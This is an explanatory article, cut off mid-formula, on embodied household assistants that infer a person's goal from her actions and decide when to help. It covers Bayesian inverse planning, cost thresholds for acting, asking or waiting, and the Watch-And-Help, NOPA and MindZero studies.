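# Embodied assistants that infer human goals in order to help

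## Inferring a goal and deciding whether to help

An embodied assistant is a robot or simulated agent that shares a physical space with a person and helps with what the person is doing. Many assistants are not fully told what the person wants, so they infer it from the person's movements, actions and words, and then act on the inference. Their designers draw on psychology to understand how people infer each other's goals from behaviour, and on decision theory to determine when a guess is good enough to act on.

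Suppose a woman takes a plate from a kitchen cupboard, sets it on the counter and then takes out a second one. A robot stands near the cutlery drawer, and she has said nothing to it. It could carry forks and glasses to the kitchen table, stay where it is, or ask her who is coming to supper. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this scene as an illustration. A simulated household robot has several guesses about the table a person is setting, and one becomes more probable when the person grabs a second plate.

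In this section, the machine is the helper and the woman is the helped person. Her goal is the state of the world she is trying to bring about, such as two places laid at the kitchen table. Researchers often write a goal as a list of countable conditions, or goal predicates, such as ON(plate, kitchen table): 2. Her plan is the sequence of steps she means to take to reach the goal, perhaps plates first and forks afterwards. Her intention is the particular movement she is about to make, such as closing her hand on the second plate. A motion forecast is narrower still, a prediction of where her hand or body will be over the next fraction of a second to several seconds, and a machine can produce one without any estimate of her goal.

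Two people with the same goal may follow different plans, and one movement can serve several goals. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks up a cup, who may want to drink from it or hand it to somebody else. A robot that perfectly predicted the woman's hand movements would keep out of her way, but without knowing her goal it might still take the forks to the wrong room.

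People start to infer goals and decide whether to help before they can talk much. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months on ten tasks in which a man ran into trouble. In one, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it. In another, he tried to put magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. Each task had a control version with the same objects but no problem, in which he threw the marker down on purpose or bumped into the doors while lifting the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. In six of the ten tasks, the infants helped significantly more often than in the control version, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and about 84 per cent of the helping acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man looked at the child or said anything about his difficulty.

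The control versions matter most because they changed only the evidence about what the man wanted. The marker lay on the floor in both versions, so an infant who merely liked fetching things would have fetched it in both. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans also handed over objects that a caretaker was reaching for, but they did not reliably help in the other kinds of task. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes a goal easy to read, and they leave open whether the children helped in more kinds of task because they read goals better or because they were more willing to help. A robot's designer supplies the willingness to help, so the remaining problem is inferring the goal.

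### From actions to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, described goal inference mathematically. A planner works out actions that would reach a given goal, while inverse planning starts from the actions and looks for a goal that would have made them a sensible plan. This assumes that people plan approximately rationally, given what they believe about the world. Their beliefs matter because a person who opens an empty cupboard may want a plate just as much as one who opens the right cupboard.

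The inference itself is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the goal posterior, the probability the helper assigns to a goal after watching the person act. The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way. The second is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person acted. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The helper computes the product for each candidate goal, then divides by the total so that the posteriors add up to 1.

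Zhang and colleagues argue that the prior matters because a goal that includes every object in the apartment fits nearly anything the person picks up, so it scores very well on likelihood alone. Such a goal is absurd, and only a low prior keeps its overall score low.

The likelihood needs a model of how people act when they have a goal. If the model had people always choose the best action, a single detour would give the true goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence could bring it back. The usual remedy is a "noisily rational" or Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely and poor ones remain possible:

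P(action a | goal g, situation s) = exp(β × Q(a, s, g)) / Z

Q is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the only penalty is for time, Q is minus the number of steps still to go. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how closely the person sticks to the best action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. If one action leaves 10 steps to go and the only other leaves 12, the model gives the better action a probability of 0.73 at β = 0.5, 0.88 at β = 1, and more than 0.99 at β = 3.

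Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, use this formula as a starting point for a person the helper has not met, then adjust it to what that person does. The adjustment is needed because the formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, and a good deal of human behaviour does not follow that pattern. Some people in their experiments kept to a fixed path whatever the helper did. People also forget things. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models users with bounded memory, so it hardly needs the noise, and its assistant uses running estimates of the particular user to decide when to step in.

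Fern and colleagues also assume that the helper is given a list of possible goals in advance. They write that a helper without a description of its environment can usually learn one, but that doing without the list of goals is "more problematic", because the helper never observes a goal directly. The posterior probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1 even if the true goal is not among them. If the woman is packing plates for a house move and the list contains only meals, the helper can still assign a very high probability to one of the meals.

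### Act, wait or ask

The woman at the cupboard is either laying the kitchen table for two or about to eat alone at the coffee table in the living room. In this illustration, each goal has a prior probability of 0.5, and she would take a second plate with probability 0.8 if two people were eating and 0.1 if she were alone (she might want to cover a dish with it). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40 and 0.05, so once she takes a second plate, the posterior probability of supper for two is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89.

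Whether 0.89 is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose correct help saves her 10 steps under either goal. Wrong help adds 30, because she has to notice that the forks are in the other room, fetch them and start again. If the helper cannot ask, and p is the posterior for supper for two, laying the kitchen table saves an expected 10p − 30(1 − p) steps. That is positive only when p is above 0.75, so at 0.89 the helper should go ahead.

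If the assistant asks what her goal is and she answers truthfully, it can give the right help whichever goal she has. The interruption counts as a loss of 4 steps, so asking saves 10 − 4 = 6 steps.

| Posterior for supper for two | Help at once | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −10 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.89 | 5.6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 7.6 | 6 | 0 |

Acting at once beats asking only when the probability that the person is laying the table for two is above 0.9, so at 0.89 the helper asks. Suppose that before it speaks, she turns towards the kitchen table, which is twice as likely if she is laying it for two as if she isn't. The odds double from 8:1 to 16:1, the probability rises to 0.94, and the helper fetches the forks without asking. In general, if correct help saves B steps, wrong help adds C steps and a question takes q steps, helping is better than doing nothing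 when the probability that the inferred goal is right exceeds C / (B + C), and acting is better than asking when it exceeds 1 − q / (B + C).

The value of deliberately waiting for that turn is harder to calculate, because it depends on what she might do next. Suppose the probability that she turns towards the kitchen table is 0.6 if she is laying it for two and 0.3 if she is not. If she turns, the helper acts, for an expected saving of 7.6 steps. If she does something else, the posterior drops to 0.82 and the helper asks, for an expected saving of 6. The weighted average is 6.9, compared with 6 for asking straight away. Waiting is therefore better if the delay reduces her saving by less than about 0.9 of a step. If a step of delay reduces it by a full step, asking now is slightly better.

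Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had already described this kind of comparison for office software, weighing the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting, not acting and opening a dialogue. His example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email.

A helper can do useful work while it waits to learn the person's goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an assistant that will learn the true objective later, and derives a rule for how it should act until then. The assistant should trade off the expected reward against its ability to serve a range of possible objectives afterwards. In the kitchen, this might mean putting a fork on the counter, where the woman can pick it up on her way to either table. In *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated helper hands plates to the person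 when it cannot tell which table she has in mind.

Using any of these thresholds assumes that the posterior is accurate, but the posterior depends on β. Suppose the woman at the cupboard could only take the second plate or close the door. If the designer doubles β, the same observation gives a posterior of 0.99, and the helper acts at once. If the designer halves β, it gives 0.73, and the helper should not act even when it cannot ask. A designer who overestimates how consistently people pursue their goals will build a helper that asks too little, and the error will not show in the helper's calculations.

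### A decision problem with a hidden goal

The supper example involves one decision, but Fern and colleagues treat assistance as a series of decisions. An episode starts with a state of the world and a goal, which the person picks from a finite list. The person and the helper take turns, and the helper may do nothing on its turn. Each action has a reward or a penalty, always from the person's point of view, and the helper has to make the expected total as good as possible. It sees the entire state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal.

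If the helper knew the human's goal, it would face a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. When the goal is hidden, there is in effect one such process for each possible goal, and the helper doesn't know which one it is in. So it has to remember the whole history, because an action from ten steps ago may be its best clue to the goal.

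Fern and colleagues prove that solving these problems exactly is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that nobody has a method whose running time stays manageable as the problems grow. The cases behind the proof are peculiar, though. In them the person's actions give away practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. People who fetch plates are more informative, and so the helper in the experiments gets by with a shortcut. After each action by the person it updates the posterior. It then scores each thing it could do by how well that would turn out under each goal, and weights the scores by the posteriors:

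score of action a = sum over goals g of P(g | history) × Q_g(a)

Q_g(a) is the value of taking action a and then helping as well as possible with goal g. The shortcut treats the helper as if it would know the goal one step from now. Doing nothing for a moment therefore tends to score well when the goals are hard to tell apart, and asking a question that carries a penalty never does. Fern and colleagues think a little look-ahead search would let their helper handle questions, but they did not test this.

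They have a stronger result for the special case where wrong help does no harm and the person always accepts help that suits the goal. The helper always offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their priors. Each rejected offer then rules out goals with at least half of the remaining weight. With 64 equally likely goals, the helper can make at most six wrong offers before it identifies the person's goal.

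One of their two game-like experiments fits this case. A person crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and must open a door to leave each square. The helper tries to open the right door first. With 12 graduate students as players, two versions of the helper saved 55 and 51 per cent of the person's actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and a helper that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. The helper never chose to do nothing, as the threshold C / (B + C) implies when C is zero. In simulations, searching three moves ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent and the time for each decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

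The other game was a kitchen with eight recipes, where the person could not ignore what the helper did. A version of the helper that waited until one recipe clearly stood out saved 54 per cent, while a less cautious version saved 64 per cent. However, the players were computer science students in a single session, and results varied a good deal between them.

Fern and colleagues assume that the person acts without considering the helper, an assumption later work often drops. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still has a robot update a posterior over goals after each human action, but it looks for a joint strategy for person and robot. Such a model is an assistance game, in which the two share one objective that only the person knows. The same family of models is the source of the argument that a robot unsure of that objective has reason to let a person switch it off.

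### Speedup

The percentages above count the actions that a person no longer has to take. Work on household helpers, including the experiments in the simulated apartments of VirtualHome, more often reports speedup, which compares how long the task takes:

speedup = steps needed alone / steps needed with help − 1

Puig and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both define speedup as the number of steps a person needs alone divided by the number needed with a helper, minus 1, though Zhang and colleagues report it as a percentage. If a woman needs 100 steps to lay the table alone and 80 with a helper, the speedup is 100 / 80 − 1 = 0.25. Halving the number of steps gives a speedup of 1, not 0.5. If the helper gets in the way and the task takes 125 steps, the speedup is −0.2.

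An average speedup can hide cases where the helper slows the person down. Suppose the helper in the supper example always acts at a probability of 0.89, on a task that takes 100 steps alone. In eight cases out of nine it cuts the task to 90 steps, and in the ninth it stretches it to 130. The average speedup is about 0.07, which looks like modest and steady help. Speedup also counts only steps, so a broken plate doesn't affect it unless someone has to sweep the floor before supper.

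### Mistakes in a physical room

A program that answers questions can also misread what a person wants, but the person decides what to do with the answer. Fern and colleagues also tested their model on such a case, a desktop tool that suggests three folders out of 226 when someone opens or saves a file. A user who wants a different folder can navigate to it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) formally models an assistant that can only give advice. The person chooses the action, so the assistant affects the world only through that choice.

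A robot carrying forks changes the world directly, so by the time the woman sees that it has misread her goal, the forks are in the wrong room and somebody has to bring them back. This is why the example set the harm of wrong help at three times the benefit of correct help. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a helper that commits too early to a wrong goal and then switches to another can incur "large penalties".

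Some mistakes cannot be undone, however many steps the helper takes. In the kitchen game the helper could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but Fern and colleagues did not let it pour anything into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible. They could instead have set a very large penalty for a wrong pour. With C at 1,000 steps and the other numbers as before, the helper would need a posterior of 0.99 to pour if it could not ask, and 0.996 to pour without asking if it could. An error in β or a goal missing from the list does the most harm when posteriors are that high, so a flat prohibition is easier to defend, although it stops the helper from pouring even when the recipe is obvious.

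A middle course is to avoid actions that would put a likely goal out of reach. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two helpers in a game of doors, keys and gems. The first samples a goal from the posterior and pursues it, which can make another goal unreachable. The second minimises the expected cost over all the goals, and in the same situation it keeps both likely goals reachable. The second policy is safer as long as the posterior is roughly right. In the one problem where the inference was inaccurate, the second helper failed, while the first sometimes gave the right help.

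## Watch-And-Help: learning a goal from one demonstration

The helper in the supper example had to guess the goal from two plates and a turn of the body. A complete demonstration makes the problem easier, and *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021) sets a challenge based on one. In the Watch stage, the helper sees a simulated person carry out a complete household task once. In the Help stage, the person wants the same result in a different apartment, and the helper works alongside her to reach it in as few steps as possible. They fail if they haven't finished after 250 steps.

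A helper can fail this test because it misread the goal or because it is bad at helping. Since the test has two stages, an experimenter can distinguish these causes by giving the same helper the true goal, the goal it inferred or a random goal, and comparing the results.

### The simulated home and the person in it

The apartments belong to VirtualHome-Social, which extends an earlier simulator, VirtualHome. In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to describe household activities and turn them into short programs, such as walking to the television, switching it on and sitting down on the sofa. Characters in the simulator then acted out the programs, with full information about every object in the home. VirtualHome-Social lets several characters act at once and limits what each of them can see. It also adds a simulated person and an interface that lets a real person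 take her place. In his doctoral thesis on the project, also titled *VirtualHome*, Puig Fernández (2023) argues that simulation lets researchers develop assistants safely and at scale before putting them in real homes.

The simulator represents each apartment as a scene graph. Each object is a node with a class and a physical state, such as "open" for a cabinet, and the links between nodes represent the objects' relative positions. A character acts by naming an action and an object, such as "grab object 3", and it can only handle objects it can see. Walking covers one metre per step, so fetching a glass from another room uses a fair number of the 250 steps. On average, a character has 167 actions to choose from at each step.

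The simulated person also has to search for objects, because she knows which ones exist but not where they are. She sees only what is in the same room and not shut inside a container. At first she considers every location equally likely for each object, and she rules locations out as she looks. To plan, she picks one arrangement of the apartment that fits what she has seen and assumes it is correct until something contradicts it.

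Her planning has two levels. Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences and concentrates on the promising ones, chooses the order in which to satisfy the conditions in her goal. A second planner then works backwards from the next condition. For plate 12 to be on table 31, she must be holding the plate next to the table; to hold the plate, she must be near it; so she walks towards the plate. After that one step, she plans again from scratch, which takes about 0.05 seconds. She therefore reacts to a helper by planning around whatever it has changed, without modelling what it is trying to do.

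Puig and colleagues showed eight people 15 videos each and asked them to rate how human the character's behaviour looked on a scale of 1 to 5. The simulated person averaged 3.38 and characters controlled by humans averaged 3.72. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one. Some raters noticed that the human-controlled characters didn't look for objects in unlikely places. One might expect the simulated person to do so, because its search starts with every place treated as equally likely.

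### Goals as lists of conditions

A goal in the challenge is a list of 2 to 8 predicates with their counts. For example, `ON(plate, dinner table): 2` is satisfied when any two plates are on the dinner table. The 30 types of predicate come from five household activities.

| Activity | Objects | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the dinner table | plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | dinner table |
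| Washing dishes | plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | dishwasher |
| Putting groceries away | cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | fridge |
| Preparing a simple meal | everything on the groceries list, and a coffee pot | dinner table |
| Reading with a snack | cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | coffee table, while the person sits on the sofa with a book |

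Nearly every object appears in more than one activity and has a different destination in each, so a helper that misidentifies the activity will work against the person.

There are 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. All the test goals are combinations that do not occur in training, and the Help stage takes place in two apartments that the helpers have never worked in. Each goal in the first test set comes from a single activity, while each goal in the second mixes two activities, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes.

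### Reading the demonstration

Puig and colleagues trained a neural network to go straight from the demonstration to the list of conditions, instead of inferring the goal by inverse planning. At each step, a transformer (a network that relates the items in a set to one another) summarises the objects in view. An LSTM, a network that carries information forward through a sequence, then processes these summaries in order, and the system averages its output over the whole demonstration. Thirty small classifiers, one for each type of predicate, then estimate how many times each predicate occurs in the goal. The training material included 5,303 demonstrations in addition to the 1,011 tasks.

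Watch-And-Help measured the network's inferences by precision, the share of inferred conditions that were in the goal, and recall, the share of the goal's conditions that the network inferred.

| What the network received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All the states in the demonstration | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The final state only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The person's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All the states, with two activities mixed | 0.68 | 0.64 |
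| Chance | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The goal is a final state, but inferring it also requires the earlier states of the demonstration. An apple on the dinner table may have been there from the start, and only the earlier states show whether the person put it there.

The near-perfect score with actions is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated person moves an object to a new place only when her goal requires it. The goal is therefore nearly explicit in a list of her actions. A robot with a camera would first have to recognise the actions, and real people also move things for reasons unrelated to the task.

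The network inferred single-activity goals more accurately than mixed ones. For every ten conditions in single-activity goals, it found about 9.6 and added about 1.7 that were not there. For every ten in mixed goals, it found about 6.4 and added about 3. When the network misses a condition, the person has more to do herself. When it adds a false one, the helper does a useless task, or a harmful one if the object belongs somewhere else. Puig and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting: the network had learned which conditions went together in the training goals and failed when they appeared in new combinations.

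### From goal to help

The most effective helper used the same two-level planner as the simulated person, with its own limited view of the apartment. A hybrid helper kept the lower-level planner but learned which condition to work on next through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. It gained 2 points whenever it or the simulated person satisfied a condition and lost 0.1 points for every step. Both helpers helped effectively with the goals they had inferred.

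A third helper learned both levels and did no better than one that acted at random. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it where it belonged. So inferring the goal correctly doesn't help much if the helper can't act on it, and in this experiment, carrying out a task was harder to learn than choosing one.

The planning helper did best when it had the true goal. But in that case it also received the person's plan and removed whatever she was about to do from its own list, so some of its advantage over planning with inferred goals may come from the plan rather than the goal.

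Even a helper that acted at random sometimes sped the task up, because opening a cabinet let the person see inside and left her one fewer place to search. On average, though, the random helper made no significant difference. A more capable helper could also mislead her about where things were. The conference talk for *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) showed a person returning to a cabinet for an apple that the helper had already taken. In other runs the helper stood in her way, because its planner chose tasks without considering the paths they would both walk. These problems can arise even when the helper has inferred the goal correctly, because two people, or a person and a machine, are working in the same rooms without telling each other what they are doing.

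### What a misread goal costs

To measure the harm from a bad inference, Puig and colleagues gave the planning helper a random goal and changed nothing else. The helper often undid the person's work. Its goal conflicted with the person's in 40 per cent of all episodes, and in 65 per cent of those about putting groceries away or preparing a meal. Overlapping lists of objects probably explain the higher figure, because everything that belongs in the fridge in one of these activities belongs on the dinner table in the other.

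In one episode, the person wanted a wine glass on the dinner table, but the helper was trying to put it in the dishwasher. She kept taking it out, and the helper kept putting it back. Both were planning competently from the state of the room, but the helper had the wrong goal. Its skill made it more of a nuisance here than a helper that acts at random, which rarely finishes anything and so rarely undoes much.

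The mixed activities are a better guide to ordinary mistakes than a random goal is, since the network usually got most of the conditions right. On those tasks, the planning helper achieved an average speedup of 0.21, but the person's success rate fell from 95.4 per cent alone to 88.6 per cent with help. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, that means failures more than doubled, from 23 to 57.

Whether such a helper is worth having depends on how bad its failures are. A person may well accept the extra failures if they only mean that the table is laid a few minutes late, but probably not if they mean that the groceries spoil.

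Puig and colleagues attribute the decline from the single-activity tasks to poorer goal recognition, which is plausible. But they report mixed-task results only for the person alone and for the helper with inferred goals. Without a run that used the true goals, we can't tell how many of the 57 failures came from misreading the goal and how many from the helper getting in the way during a more complicated task.

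### Real people

The simulated person might be unusually easy or hard to help, so Puig and colleagues also put real people in its place on 30 of the test tasks, six from each activity. In the first experiment, six people worked alone, and two of them did each task. They saw what the simulated person would have seen and chose their actions from a menu. They were slightly faster than the simulated person, but the difference was not significant.

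In the second experiment, 12 people did 90 trials, working with the planning helper, the hybrid helper or the planning helper with a random goal. Afterwards they rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about their goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person. The ratings agreed with the measured performance, so people could evidently tell when a helper had the wrong goal.

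Real people also coped better than the simulated person with the random-goal helper, succeeding more often (the difference in overall score had a p-value of 0.03). In the wine-glass task, the human player saw that the helper was trying to put the glass elsewhere and stopped competing for it, placing everything else first and coming back for the glass at the end.

This worked partly because of how the challenge is scored. A task ends as soon as every condition is satisfied, so a glass that reaches the table last stays there. In a real kitchen, the helper would then take it back to the dishwasher. The players also had to rearrange their own work to suit a machine that was meant to save them effort, and the success rate doesn't measure this extra work.

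For the other two helpers, Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between real and simulated people, and they conclude that the simulated person is generally a fair substitute in testing. The evidence for this is moderate, because the planning helper also tended to score better with real people (p = 0.1), and 30 tasks are few for detecting a difference of that size. The substitute seems least reliable when the helper is wrong, which is when a designer most needs to know what people will do. In that case, the simulation underestimated how well the helper would do with real people, because it left out their ability to notice a conflict and work around it.

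### Limits of the design

In these experiments, Puig and colleagues gave the helpers the correct class and state of every object in view, so the helpers did not have to recognise objects themselves. The simulator also provides camera images, but these were not used. A real robot would also make perception errors, and might mistake a water glass for a wine glass before it started to infer the goal.

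The demonstrations were also unusually tidy. A planner generated them for both training and testing, according to *watch and help*, the published code and data for the challenge (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021). The network was therefore tested on a character that behaves the same way as the one it learned from, and its precision of 0.85 does not show how well it would infer the goal of a person who stops halfway through to answer the phone. The experiments with real people don't show this either, because they tested how people work with a helper, not whether the network could infer a goal from watching them.

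Describing a goal as a final state makes success easy to check, but it leaves out much of what people care about in their homes, such as the order in which things happen, a preference for the good plates, or a wish that the helper stay out of the medicine cupboard. Anything outside the description also has no effect on whether the helper succeeds, so a helper that lays the table correctly but leaves six apples on the floor still counts as successful.

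The most serious limitation is that the helper settles on a goal before it starts work and never reconsiders. The person kept taking the wine glass out of the dishwasher, which was good evidence that the helper was wrong about where it belonged. Suppose the helper had begun with a probability of 0.9 that the glass belonged in the dishwasher and 0.1 that it belonged on the table. Suppose also that the person would take it out with probability 0.02 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it belonged in the dishwasher falls from 0.9 to 0.23 after one removal and to 0.01 after two. A helper that made this calculation would have stopped putting the glass in the dishwasher almost at once. Puig and colleagues also conclude that a person who corrects the helper is showing it that its inference was wrong.

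The helper could also have asked about the goal, since VirtualHome-Social lets characters send each other messages, but the helpers in these experiments did not use this feature. A later variant, Communicative Watch-And-Help, allows messages and keeps the limit of 250 steps. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes its agents as knowing their common goal from the start, so they discuss how to divide the work and don't need to infer a goal. In *NOPA*, Puig and colleagues kept the inference but removed the demonstration, so the helper has to work out the goal while the person is pursuing it.

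## Online Watch-And-Help: inferring the goal while helping

In Online Watch-And-Help, the challenge that Puig and colleagues built to test NOPA, the helper learns about the person's goal only from what she does while they both work. It gets no demonstration first, because people at home wouldn't normally do a task such as laying the table just to show a robot their goal.

When a helper must infer the goal while helping, the timing of the inference matters as well as its accuracy. A helper that commits to a goal when the person first crosses the room will often fetch the wrong things, but one that becomes certain only as she puts down the last fork is too late to save her any work.

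### 661 possible goals

Puig and colleagues draw each goal from five household activities, but they do not tell the helper what the activities are.

| Activity | What varies | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | one to three places; water or wine glasses; kitchen table or coffee table | 12 |
| Loading the dishwasher | three to seven items, chosen from forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
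| Stocking the fridge | three to seven items, chosen from salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Preparing a meal | one to three portions; cupcakes or puddings; kitchen table, coffee table or stove | 18 |
| Getting snacks | nothing (a remote control, a condiment and chips always go on the coffee table) | 1 |

There are 661 possible goals in total, which Puig and colleagues say is one or two orders of magnitude more than in earlier work. The kitchen game that Fern and colleagues used, for instance, had eight recipes. Most of the 661 goals are different ways of filling a dishwasher or a fridge. Once the person has put a fork in the dishwasher, the helper can tell where things are going, but 205 of the 315 dishwasher goals are still possible. The destination is harder to infer when the person is setting a table, because the same fork could belong on either of two tables.

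The new challenge is easier than the original in one way. The person and the helper both see the full state of the apartment, so neither has to search for anything.

### Twenty guesses at a time

Inverse planning is slow when there are many possible goals, because the helper has to work out a plan for each one and compare it with what the person did. A neural network that predicts the goal directly from behaviour is much faster, but it often does worse in unfamiliar situations. NOPA uses a network to suggest goals and inverse planning to check them.

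The network compares the apartment's current state with its initial state. From the changes, such as one more fork on the kitchen table, it estimates which goals are likely, and the helper draws 20 goal proposals from that estimate. Puig and colleagues gave the network only these two states because they had trained it on a person working alone, and the sequence of changes looks quite different once a helper joins. The comparison includes objects the helper has moved, so if the helper carried a plate to the wrong table, that could look like evidence that the person wants it there.

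A planner then simulates the person's next 15 steps under each proposed goal, and the helper watches what she actually does. The helper keeps a proposal if her action appears in its simulated plan and drops it otherwise. When no proposals are left, or when the 15 steps are over, the helper draws 20 new ones from the network.

The surviving proposals give a rough posterior over goals. If 16 survive and 12 of them put the forks on the kitchen table, the helper assigns a probability of 0.75 to the human wanting the forks there. This method is a kind of particle filtering, and each particle is a proposal with its simulated plan.

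Dropping a proposal outright after an odd action is harsher than only lowering its probability, as the Boltzmann model would. If the person turns back to close a drawer, the true goal may be dropped from the list, but it can return at the next draw.

A goal that the network seldom suggests is a bigger problem. If the network gives the true goal a probability of 0.05, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 20 proposals matches it. If the helper drew from all 661 goals with equal probability, it would miss the exact goal about 97 per cent of the time. A proposal that is slightly wrong can still be useful. For example, one with one plate too few still sends the helper to the right cupboard.

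Puig and colleagues trace one run in which the goal was to lay the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the person walked towards the dishwasher, and the helper dropped its proposals about apples and salmon, which were nearby but not in the dishwasher. At step 8 she picked up a fork. The helper, which had done nothing until then, set off at step 9 to fetch a plate. It could safely do this before it knew which table she was laying, because she would need a plate on either one. The location became certain at step 10, when she walked to the kitchen table, and it took several more actions to establish that she was laying three places.

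### Choosing what to do

A helper that considers only finished goals would miss the chance to fetch that plate early. NOPA's planner therefore looks at single conditions, or subgoals. Some come from the proposed goals and others from the simulated plans, which include passing states such as the person holding a fork. It gives each subgoal a value:

value = p × max(T_person − T_helper, 0) − T_helper − 5 × D

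p is the share of surviving proposals that include the subgoal. T_person and T_helper are the number of steps the person and the helper would each need to achieve it alone. D is the extra disturbance to the home, measured by how much further the subgoal would take the apartment from its initial state. The helper picks the subgoal with the highest value, takes one step towards it and recalculates the values.

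Suppose the helper has found a fork, and the person may want it on the kitchen table or on the coffee table. The helper can put the fork on one of them or hand it to her. The disturbance is the same for both options, so the table comparing the options leaves it out.

| Option | p | Person's steps | Helper's steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the fork on the kitchen table | 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.5 × 14 − 6 = 1 |
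| Hand it to the person | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1 × 10 − 5 = 5 |

The helper hands over the fork. With these numbers, it would go to the kitchen table only if the probability of that table rose above 0.79.

The example assumes that the planner looks at least 20 steps ahead. In the experiments it looked only 15 steps ahead, and it assigned 100 to any condition in a proposed goal that lay beyond those steps. With 100 in place of 20, putting the fork on the guessed table would score 41, so the helper would take the risk. This rule steers the helper towards jobs that the person won't get to for a while, which keeps them from reaching for the same thing. It also makes the helper more willing to act on guesses about distant conditions than about near ones, which has no obvious benefit.

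The formula also counts wrong help as useless but not harmful. If the helper puts the fork on the wrong table, it has wasted six steps, but the person may also have to go and get the fork. If that takes her another 10 steps, the expected value of guessing is 0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −4, and the helper would do better to stand still. The disturbance term doesn't correct for this, because it counts a fork on the wrong table as no further from its drawer than a fork on the right one.

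The disturbance term makes the helper put back objects the person doesn't need. In one run, the helper had picked up a fork when the person put down the last one she needed, and it returned its fork to where it had found it. Subgoals from the initial state also let the helper wait. Leaving an object in its original place takes no steps and scores zero, so the helper does nothing until another subgoal scores above zero.

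### How well NOPA helped

Puig and colleagues trained the proposal network on 6,000 episodes of the simulated person working alone in five apartments. They tested the helpers on 100 tasks in two other apartments, running each task three times. A planning helper that knew the true goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, meaning that a task that would take 100 steps alone would take about 44 with help.

That is more than the speedup of 1 that two equally fast workers would reach by splitting a job evenly. The helper may sometimes have started closer to the objects than the person did. Averaging ratios also gives a lot of weight to the few tasks where help made an enormous difference.

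NOPA had the highest speedup of all the helpers that had to infer the goal. Puig and colleagues chart the speedups without giving the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. Another helper used the best method from the original challenge and planned at every step for the single most probable goal. It did worse than NOPA, which keeps several guesses about the goal. The gap widened when both used a network trained on only 300 episodes, which suggests that keeping several guesses matters most when the guesses are poor.

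The other comparisons each removed one part of NOPA. Goal inference was much less accurate when the proposals came from a uniform distribution instead of the network. Without inverse planning to filter out bad proposals, the helper took longer to infer the goal fairly accurately, and the speedup fell significantly. Without the disturbance term, the speedup fell only slightly, but the helper made 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

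One baseline did not infer the goal. It was based on empowerment, the idea of increasing a person's ability to reach many different goals. At each step it sampled 20 goals at random and worked on the subgoal that appeared most often in the plans for them. Its speedup was low because, with 661 possible goals in the home, few actions serve enough of them to be of much use to someone who has only one.

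All these results depend on an unusually good model of the simulated person, because the same planner both controlled her and predicted her next 15 steps. Puig and colleagues therefore also recruited 10 people who had never used the system and ran 40 trials on 10 of the test tasks. Participants worked alone, with NOPA, with the single-goal helper or with a helper that had a random goal, and they did not know which helper they had. The helpers ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's speedup with real people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person (p = 0.40). This is encouraging, but 10 tasks are only enough to detect a large difference.

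### Training a language model without labelled goals

Each of the 6,000 training episodes was labelled with the person's true goal. A simulator supplies these labels automatically, but in real homes somebody would have to ask people repeatedly what they had been trying to do. In *MindZero*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhang and colleagues train a language model to infer goals from behaviour alone.

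In the household tests the model reads a text description of the apartment and of the person's actions so far. It then writes ten hypotheses about her goal and attaches a probability to each. During training it receives a reward for hypotheses that would make her actions likely:

reward = Σ q_i × log(L_i × P_i) − Σ q_i × log q_i

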